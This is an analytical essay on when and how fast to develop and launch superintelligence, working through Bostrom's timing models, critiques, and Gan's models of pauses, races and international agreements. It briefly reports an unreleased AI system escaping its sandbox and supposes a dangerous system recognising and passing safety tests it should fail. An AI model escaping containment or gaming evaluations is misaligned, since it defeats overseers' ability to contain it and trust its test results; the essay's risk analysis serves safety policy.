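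The most serious objection to the 97 percent figure arises from a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His simple model therefore produces the same result for a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. Nearly everyone would call such a launch monstrous. Yet the original gamble is arguably worse, because it has a 97 percent chance of leaving no survivors, whereas 3 percent of humanity is 240 million people who could have children and rebuild.

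Bostrom replies that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He points out that the model ignores the falling value of extra years and how the gains and losses are distributed, and that his later models add some of what is missing. He also argues that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are equal. The lottery would also produce very unequal outcomes, which some people consider bad in itself.

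That is a fair defence of the simple model, and he also writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But the abstract describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting", based on the more complicated models. Those models still treat, say, a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 10% of people dying for certain, so the objection still applies to them.

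Häggström adds that people care about more than their own years of life, and that he himself cares about future generations. Bostrom does consider the concern that people alive today have for one another, but thinks it roughly cancels out, because the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents'. This reasoning leaves out any wish for humanity to continue.

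Suppose the simple model also includes a wish for humanity to survive, which each person values as much as their own remaining 40 years, and that humanity is safe if nobody launches. If value is proportional to years, the limit on acceptable risk falls only from 97 to 94 percent, because the added value is small next to 1,400 years of life. At a curvature of 0.26 the limit falls from 93 to 87 percent, and at 0.8 it falls from 51 to 34 percent.

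## Choosing how long to delay

Bostrom's 97 percent threshold comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but a launch next year may be safer than a launch today. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another month of safety work removes more danger than people face by living that month without the new system.

### A rule for humanity's survival

The simplest timing rule comes from a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites. The only goal in the model is human survival. Waiting exposes people to a state hazard, an ongoing risk from other threats such as nuclear war. Launching AI carries a one-time risk, but a successful launch ends the other threats for good.

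Call the yearly background hazard m, the risk of launching now p, and the rate at which safety work reduces that risk g. Over a short wait:

1. The risk of launching falls by g × p, which is the gain.
2. There is a chance m that another disaster comes first. It costs something only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m × (1 − p).
3. The two are equal at the best moment to launch.

**Launch when risk = m ÷ (m + g)**

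Here g is a continuous rate, so a fall of 10 percent a year means a g of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that takes 38 years.

A government that cares mainly about its own survival would launch sooner. If it thought it had a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would accept a risk of about 9 percent from launching. If a new safety technique then cut that risk from 12 to 8 percent, the government could decide to launch even though humanity as a whole should still wait.

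### Adding ordinary deaths

Bostrom's first timing model replaces the survival of humanity with the life expectancy of people alive today. The cost of waiting is now much higher, because people die of old age and disease as well as in global disasters. As in his simple comparison, people have a yearly hazard of death of 1/40 before the launch (m₀) and 1/1,400 after a successful one (m₁). If the risk starts at p₀, launching after t years gives

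**Expected years = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−gt)) ÷ m₁**

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Waiting one month lowers it by 0.44 percentage points, which is worth 6.1 years of life expectancy, and people also live through the month itself. Against that, each person has a 0.21 percent chance of dying during the month and missing a launch that offers 700 years on average. That costs 1.5 years, so waiting is well worth it. The balance changes as the risk falls:

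| Risk of launching now | Gain from waiting a month | Loss from waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 18.6% | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 10% | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the general rule:

**Launch when risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + g)**

Bostrom derives the same result with calculus in the appendix to his paper, using g for the yearly percentage and r for the continuous rate. In the example, the threshold is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 18.6 percent, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. Launching then gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

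### Fast and slow safety progress

The best delay depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk, but faster safety progress doesn't always make the best delay shorter. The table applies the rule to three starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21 years |
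| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table in Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years where this one has 31. That looks like a copying slip, since his formula gives 31.4 and 14.3 is the answer for a starting risk of 80 percent.)

The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that further delay would reduce it little, and if progress is very slow, people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell.

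As the top row shows, the rule is to launch at once if safety research almost stalls while the risk is 50 percent. Most people would see a stalled research programme as a reason to hold back or look for another approach. The model gives the opposite result because it includes only two causes of death, a failed launch and ordinary causes, and leaves out everyone who would be born later.

### The death rate is too high

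A hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, about three times the actual rate of 0.8 percent, so the model overstates how many people would die during a delay.

With 0.8 percent in the rule, the threshold falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and the wait grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait for them is somewhat shorter, perhaps 17 years, which is still almost twice the model's 9.4 years. The difference is smaller when safety progress is faster. If the risk halves every year, the wait grows from 3.9 years to 5.6.

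### Discounting, a better life and curvature

Bostrom then lets people care less about later years and lets life improve after the launch. With pure time preference δ, and quality weights q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it, his condition becomes

**Launch when risk = [m₀ + δ − (q₀ ÷ q₁) × (m₁ + δ)] ÷ (m₀ + δ + g)**

For a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, it gives these waits:

| Pure time preference | Life after launch as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
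|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the first column and shortens it in the others. If a successful launch only adds years, most of those years are centuries away, so an impatient person has less reason to risk the next few decades for them. If it also makes life much better, the improvement starts immediately, and an impatient person wants it sooner. In this example, the two effects cancel when life after the launch is about 23 percent better than life now.

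The prospect of a better life after launch justifies launching sooner, but only up to a point. At a pure time preference of 3 percent, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching while the risk is above 34 percent, because a short wait would improve the chance of getting that life. If the risk starts at 50 percent, people should still wait 3.6 years.

Curvature makes people more cautious. Bostrom adds his middle value for curvature, 0.26, to the case with 3 percent discounting and a life twice as good. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. If it is 20 percent, people should wait 1.1 years instead of launching at once.

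### Reaching capability, then pausing

So far the rule has assumed, unrealistically, that a superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety work always proceeds at the same rate. Bostrom therefore splits the delay into the time before developers can build the system and any pause between building it and deploying it widely.

He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then examine the real system, run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Before then, they can only study weaker models and develop methods that might carry over to it. He calls this a "safety windfall". He models a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks to months, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and then a long period in which the risk barely falls.

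The simple rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. The first 16 months halve the risk, and the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The table shows the best length of pause without discounting or any change in the quality of life, first at Bostrom's death rate and then at the actual one.

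| Risk when the system is ready | Pause at 2.5% deaths a year | Risk at launch | Pause at 0.8% deaths a year | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% | 4 months | 0.7% |
| 5% | 4 months | 3.3% | 16 months | 2.5% |
| 20% | 16 months | 10% | 16 months | 10% |
| 50% | 16 months | 25% | 6.3 years | 19% |
| 80% | 5.9 years | 32% | 15.5 years | 26% |

Most of these pauses end exactly when a phase of rapid progress ends. Bostrom's own runs cover eight scenarios, with the system 0 to 20 years away, and include discounting and curvature. They also support pauses of months or a few years across a wide range of starting risks. At the actual death rate, that advice still works well for moderate risks but not for high ones.

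The model assumes that nothing can go wrong before launch. But an unreleased OpenAI system has already escaped its sandbox, so a dangerous system is a risk even before it is launched. If such a system carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, a 16-month pause would add a 15 percent risk. Pausing would still be worthwhile if it cut the launch risk from 50 to 25 percent. If it cut the launch risk from 20 to 10 percent, launching immediately would be safer, and it would be safer still if nobody had built the system yet.

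### Should developers hurry to that point?

If a month of safety work achieves more once the system exists, it may be best to build it sooner. When Bostrom lets developers speed up the first stage, the best plan often has them launch earlier than they would by default, even with a pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, building the system would take five years at the normal pace, and the best plan has them launch after 1.3 years.

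This works only if they really do stop. Take a 50 percent risk again. Suppose developers can either build the system now or take five more years, during which the risk falls by 5 percent a year to 39 percent. In both cases they might then pause for 16 months and halve the risk, or they might launch immediately. Here is how likely the pause has to be, assuming it is equally likely on both paths, before hurrying gives people a better expected life:

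| Deaths a year before launch | No discounting, life as good as now | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 57% | 34% |
| 0.8% | Hurrying is never better | 86% |

At the actual death rate, hurrying makes sense only for people who discount the future or expect a much better life, and who are also very confident that the pause will happen. That confidence is hard to justify because developers who have just raced each other to build the system will be under strong pressure to use it. Bostrom himself thinks that intense competition largely determines how fast they build it.

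The windfall is also an assumption, because no one has measured how much faster researchers reduce the risk from a superintelligence once they have one. A system capable enough to help them might also be capable enough to mislead them.

### A policy instead of a date

Choosing a launch date in advance makes little sense if researchers will learn more about the danger before then. Bostrom therefore uses his testing model to find the best policy, a rule for whether to launch or wait after each possible set of test results.

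In the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it is finished. The risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely. Safety work reduces the risk in the same phases as before, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 40 percent risk has a 40 percent chance of failing the test. After each result, the researchers update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the risk levels that made the result likely.

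The average risk is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the first test. The estimate falls to 24 percent if the system passes and rises to 64 percent if it fails. A second pass, after the risk has fallen by another fifth, brings the estimate down to 13 percent.

Under the best policy, the system is usually launched within a year or two, or later if it was very dangerous to begin with. Compared with launching on the best fixed date, using tests sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. Either way, people do better on average, but only by a small percentage. Bostrom attributes the small size of the gain partly to his assumption that tests are rare and crude, able to pick out a terrible system but not to reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

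He also assumes that a dangerous system cannot hide from the tests. Suppose such a system recognised half of the tests it should have failed, and passed those. One pass would then lower the estimate from 40 percent only to 34 percent. An analyst who ignored this possibility would launch too early, and the error would be largest for the most dangerous systems.

Even good tests are useless unless decision-makers are willing to act on a failure. Bostrom acknowledges this, but his model assumes they are willing.

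### Medicine without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is weaker if people can live longer without a launch. In the first timing model, halving the death rate before launch extends the wait in the standard example from 9.4 years to 15.3. If ordinary medicine lowered the death rate to 1/1,400, a launch would add no years of life, and the only reason to take the risk would be better quality of life.

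The improvement can affect the decision before it arrives. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

The writer DaystarEld objects that Bostrom admits life extension without superintelligence could change the answer considerably, but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom models safety progress in great detail, with phases, scenarios and tests, but gives this kind of life extension only a few paragraphs and some tables that assume it has happened. His main tables therefore assume its probability is close to zero.

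This is a fair criticism, but the effect depends on the probability. A 25 percent chance that the death rate soon halves would lengthen the 9.4-year wait by only about a year. Someone who thinks such medicine is more likely than not, perhaps because existing AI models will help develop it, should wait several years longer. Bostrom has replied to similar comments that progress on ageing has been slow so far, and that if weaker AI could speed it up, that is another reason to have any pause late rather than early.

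### Old and young, sick and healthy

The rule gives old and young people very different launch dates. An 80-year-old has roughly a 6 percent chance of dying in the next year. In the standard example, the rule tells them to accept a 36 percent risk and wait about three years. A 30-year-old in a rich country will have a yearly chance of dying well below 1 percent for another two decades, and should want to wait more than 20 years. (This assumes that a successful launch would make the 80-year-old young again.)

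Bostrom adds that people in poverty or pain have less to lose and more to gain. Many moral theories give extra weight to the worst off, which he thinks favours an earlier launch. He also points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, so their youth doesn't favour waiting.

It is less obvious whether the old count as worse off than the young, since they have less time left but have already lived longer. Bostrom rejects counting the years people have already lived. In his example, two patients aged 10 and 20 will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let only one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less. He suggests counting the length of a whole life instead, which is the same for both patients.

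His argument from poverty depends on poor people getting the benefits. In the model, everyone has a life expectancy of 1,400 years after getting the treatments. If only a tenth of people got them and everyone else's life expectancy stayed the same, the average would still be 176 years, and the best delay in the standard example would rise only from 9.4 years to 11.5. But nine in ten people would be risking their lives without benefiting. The average doesn't show this, so giving priority to the worst off could just as well favour waiting until there is a credible plan to share the gains.

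### What if people care about those who come later?

Häggström is struck that Bostrom counts only people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future. Häggström thinks readers will take the paper as advice to hurry, and he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, since Bostrom can answer objections by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. He also blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future generations for later, when it may be too late.

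He also fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally. He worries in particular that the paper will encourage Amodei, though Amodei has since called for a slower pace.

Bostrom has replied to other critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. He adds that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries. But a slogan about when to go fast and when to go slow is policy advice, despite the paper's disclaimer about policy, and many people will remember only the slogan.

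Even a modest concern for later generations justifies a longer delay. In the standard example, if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 6 percent. On the impersonal view, Binder's rule is the better guide, and it would justify waiting 38 years at the same rate of safety progress.

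### Pauses that go wrong

All of these models treat the launch date as something that society can simply choose. Bostrom lists many ways in which a real pause could make things worse:

- It comes too early, seems pointless, and leaves people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Work continues in secret or moves to less careful developers.
- An exemption for national security shifts development from companies to the military.
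- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so capabilities jump when the pause ends and society has no time to adapt.
- A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban, or enforcing it requires a dangerous amount of state power.

He doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, so we can't conclude from the list that a pause would do more harm than good. But a pause would have to reduce risk by more than it added. Suppose a badly run pause added 5 percentage points to the risk. If it would otherwise cut the risk from 50 to 25 percent, it would still be well worth having, but if it would otherwise cut the risk from 5 to 3.3 percent, it would leave people in more danger than before.

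The harm also depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer pausing while it is ahead, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which might cover the four-month burst of safety progress in the example but not the full 16 months.

A government could impose a longer pause, but this would raise the chance that the pause lasts too long. It could instead allow a launch once the system meets a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, though the standard would be hard to write. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests a limited agreement in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

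### A date that keeps moving

The rule sets a level of risk at which to launch, so the wait eventually ends if the risk falls as expected. A society that plans to launch in nine years would then get 8.4 years when it redid the calculation a year later. It could find every year that it should wait another nine only if the risk didn't fall as expected.

The launch date does keep moving if safety work repeatedly disappoints. Suppose the risk is stuck at 30 percent, but each year researchers promise that it will start to fall by 10 percent a year. Following the rule would mean waiting another 4.5 years each time. If the researchers admitted that progress had stopped, it would mean launching at a 30 percent risk, which few people would accept. So a society that followed the rule would have a strong incentive to keep believing the promises.

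Bostrom describes two other ways the launch could be delayed endlessly. People often give far more weight to the immediate future than a constant discount rate implies, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, they may decide to wait a little longer. The people in charge might also always be healthy and not very old, so that each new group has good reasons to wait a few decades. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent endless delay, but that it could still happen if one developer or an international body had full control over the date.

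## Pacing rules when safety progress is unknown and a rival is close

Bostrom's models give a date for launching a finished system, while the main proposals of 2026 would limit how fast developers build one. A government choosing among these proposals doesn't know how much safety research will achieve, and it has to worry that a rival might not slow down.

### The proposals

In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent the time on safety. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much. He wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits on the pace of progress agreed between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Training would continue under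 these measures. In a November follow-up, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, offers four options:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Compute floors.** Companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, and publish the results of that research.
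- **Lagged research models.** Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A monthly risk cap.** Outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company, which has to stay below, say, 1 percent a month.

The publication rule discourages companies from passing off capability research as safety research, since competitors could use the published results. The Project thought the risk cap would be best if governments could run it well, though it would be the hardest to enforce.

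A risk cap of 1 percent a month is looser than it sounds. If three companies each ran that risk for 30 months, the total risk would be 60 percent.

A rule can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, would delay them by only two or three days. Amodei now proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are uncertain medians from the AI Futures Project's own model.

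### How Gan models the danger

Gan follows one company through the 18-month takeoff in the Project's worked example. At full speed, the company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its computing power doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors, so capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast.

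Safety knowledge, S, reduces both the state hazard of running a model and the step hazard of moving to a stronger one:

**Hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)**

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share adds 0.086 to S and cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

At full speed, the hazard rate of catastrophe rises from about 0.005 to 1.2 per month. A rate can exceed 1, and a constant rate of 1.2 means a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month (1 − e^(−1.2)). Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

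Gan gets the 8.3 percent by working backwards from two of the Project's guesses, a 75 percent risk of losing control at full speed and a 40 percent risk under a good risk cap:

1. A 75 percent probability is the same as a total hazard of 1.386 over the takeoff, and 40 percent is the same as 0.511.
2. Gan treats the risk cap as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share.
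3. Running the first model for that extra year adds 0.018.
4. The year of research therefore has to shrink the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. That takes a cut of 8.3 percent a month.

He calls this the fitted productivity.

### The minimum learning time

A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling on the hazard and a limit on delay. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The limit on delay is 12 months for any level of capability, because the Project thinks a rival would need about that long to catch up with a leader that stopped.

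1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Cutting it by a factor of 57 takes 4.05 units of safety knowledge, or 5.8 halvings.
3. The company learns fastest when it puts all its computing power into safety. This is 20 times the usual share, but it only multiplies learning by 2.74, because half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns. Knowledge then grows by 0.236 a month.
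4. The minimum learning time is 4.05 ÷ 0.236 = 17.2 months.
5. Development may take at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety productivity is at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

If productivity were half the fitted value, the regulator would have to allow a delay of at least 16 months or raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month. Even these minimums might be too low, because the calculation assumes the company can spend everything on safety and still finish its model.

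Gan gets the same minimum productivity when he lowers the full-speed risk from 75 percent to 25, 10 or 5 percent, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. The result is much more sensitive to what people think a pause would achieve. If the Project had guessed that its risk cap would reduce the risk to 60 percent instead of 40, refitting the model with the same ceiling would give a minimum learning time of about 31.5 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

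### Learning first and developing later

Gan also describes a policy that does keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can develop new models at the original pace with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50. It puts the other 87.5 percent into safety, and every advance arrives exactly a year late.

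This is the policy that costs customers 13 percent of the value of their services over five years, because they get nothing for the first 30 months. If the company knew that productivity was at least the fitted value, it could learn for only 7.5 months and then serve customers during development:

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Risk at that productivity | Loss over two years | Loss over five years |
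|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 8% | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then also serve customers | 1 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

At full speed and with the fitted safety productivity, the risk is 75 percent. Better evidence about safety productivity is very valuable in this model, because ruling out values between 0.69 and 1 saves customers about 9 percent of five years of services. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither offer a policy that works nor show that none exists.

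The policy depends on early research still being useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became obsolete during the takeoff, the policy would require productivity higher than the fitted value.

A regulator could also ask customers to give up less. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a case where development runs at full speed and customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff. Moving the computing power behind those lost services into safety research, mostly early on, reduces the risk from 75 to 51 percent. Whether to move computing power from capability research too depends on how much computing power customers could use once development ends.

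### Comparing the risk with the lost services

Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately. Combining them requires a price for the services, a value for survival and an assumption about what loss of control would do to people.

The comparison also depends on whether services stop after a catastrophe. Gan's 13 percent is calculated as if customers survive to receive the services under either policy. If a catastrophe would end the services, full speed would deliver at most about 31 percent of their five-year value on average, because most of that value comes after the dangerous period. Learning first would deliver 92% × 87% = 80 percent. If the risk under learning first is always the same small fraction of the full-speed risk, learning first gives customers more services on average whenever the full-speed risk is above about 15 percent, even without counting the value of lives.

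For lower risks, we can estimate the break-even point with assumptions that favour full speed:

1. Suppose five years of AI services are worth as much as five years of all US output, or $425,000 a person. Losing 13 percent costs each person about $55,000.
2. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.55 percent risk of death is worth the same amount.
3. If AI would gradually prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay costs the lives of about 0.4 percent of people. The policy therefore has to lower the risk by about 0.95 percentage points.
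4. In Gan's scenario, learning first removes about 94 percent of the total hazard. It therefore breaks even if the full-speed risk is about 1 percent.

This calculation treats losing control as equivalent to everyone dying. The 94 percent figure is the weakest input. If a year of safety research removed only a tenth of the hazard, the policy would break even at a full-speed risk of about 10 percent.

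### Why early months are worth more

Gan values a month's pause like this:

**Value = knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting**

Applying the formula to his full-speed path, with safety research at its usual share, gives:

| Pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Gain from learning | Hazard of waiting | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | +0.117 |
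| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | +0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

After about month 16, pausing adds risk because the company would be holding a very dangerous model, with little development left that new knowledge could make safer.

The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for late in the takeoff, when smarter AIs could help with alignment. Bostrom's burst of rapid safety progress has a similar effect. Gan tests this by assuming that research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of early knowledge becomes obsolete. With both changes, the best start for a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2, but the pause then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45. With only one of the changes, starting at or near the beginning is still best. On these numbers, waiting gains little, and waiting too long could be disastrous. The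 case for a late pause is stronger if the danger continues after the takeoff, but in Gan's main scenario it doesn't.

When safety research is less productive than expected, a ceiling on the hazard limits the danger by lengthening the delay. In Gan's scenario, the delay is 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Compute floors keep the delay fixed and let the risk rise. If safety research achieved nothing, floors that delayed the final model by a year would raise the risk by 5 percentage points, because the company would spend longer running dangerous models. A rule on lagged research models would raise it by 17 points, because it slows development most near the end.

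### Why companies race

A company that slows down pays most of the cost itself, while nearly all of the safety benefit goes to other people. Suppose slowing down costs a company $10 billion and lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each American, or $340 billion in total, but only $10 million to the company's 10,000 staff and shareholders. Slowing down therefore easily passes a national cost-benefit test but fails one that counts only the company's costs and benefits, even if everyone at the company is frightened of AI.

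Economists have begun to model races between AI companies. Gan describes one model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which companies choose once how to divide resources between speed and safety. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, companies race over time with a fixed safety threshold.

A government can solve the problem among its own companies by slowing them all, but it then faces the same problem abroad. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with a rival country that starts six months behind, races at full speed and does less safety research. Without the rival, the leading country's companies would do best to put 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, which would leave a 6 percent risk. At that pace, the rival would overtake the leading country after about 14 months.

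Global risk includes the danger from both countries' systems:

| Policy | Global risk |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader adopts a ceiling on its own hazard | 97% |
| Leader uses lagged research models | 87% |
| Leader puts 5% of computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |
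| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% |

The ceiling and the lagged models reduce the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent, respectively. But they raise global risk, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff and give the other country time to reach highly dangerous capabilities. National analysts who left out the foreign systems would recommend a policy that made their own citizens less safe.

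All of these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, perhaps because its AI can defend everyone. If the other country's systems stayed dangerous until it finished too, the 24-month joint pause would leave a 79 percent risk instead of 7 percent. Gan doesn't offer evidence for either assumption, and for long pauses the choice between them affects the risk more than anything else in the table.

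### How long is the lead?

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei accepts a slowdown only if China doesn't overtake, and that he supports limits on chip exports and better protection against model theft. In Gan's model, the rival gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, so a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Halving the rate of copying would give the leader another 2.9 months and, if it used them to extend its pause, lower global risk by 11 percentage points. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity would give the leader another 1.3 months and, if used the same way, lower the risk by 5 points. Protecting models from theft looks more cost-effective, though Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost.

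In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any plausible lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and development and seek an agreement with China. Gan's results support Lifland on the value of a longer joint pause, provided the danger ends when one country finishes.

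### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Gan gives each country the following payoffs, which include survival, control over the future and development costs:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The 2.5 comes from valuing survival at 1 and control at 4. If both countries pause, each expects half of the control, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, and pausing subtracts 0.2, so the payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2. If both race, the risk is 40 percent and racing subtracts 0.8, so the payoff is 1.0.

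Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a joint pause. Monitoring can change this. A country that cheats on a pause gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time and 1.0 if the other country finds out and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, because its expected value is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as the value of keeping to the pause.

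The time available for detection shrinks even if both countries obey. Their capabilities are frozen, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. Inspectors then have to find violations more quickly, which costs more:

| Months into the pause | Time a violator needs to catch up | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
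|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes any agreement impossible. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. If the second country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start without cheaper monitoring.

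Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. With the much higher risks from his takeoff scenario, the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also counts overtaking a paused leader as a decisive victory. But in the main scenario the leader would still finish first after restarting, so a country that cared only about finishing first would have little reason to cheat.

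The shrinking catch-up time is more robust, because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow while capabilities stand still. The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. If the two countries didn't also limit the growth of computing power, they would need much cheaper or faster monitoring by the end of the pause than at the start.

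## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Every calculation so far has required a probability, and most of those probabilities were judgments. For most policies, it would still be a mistake to refuse to act on them.

### Uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing

Suppose that a slowdown would cost everyone half a year's consumption, after adjusting for curvature. A life is worth about 120 years' consumption, which is Jones's baseline figure after discounting. Nobody knows how far the slowdown would lower the risk that everyone dies, but the answer lies somewhere between 0 and 2 percentage points. In years of consumption per person,

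**Net benefit = 120 × fall in risk − 0.5**

The slowdown breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.42 points (0.5 ÷ 120).

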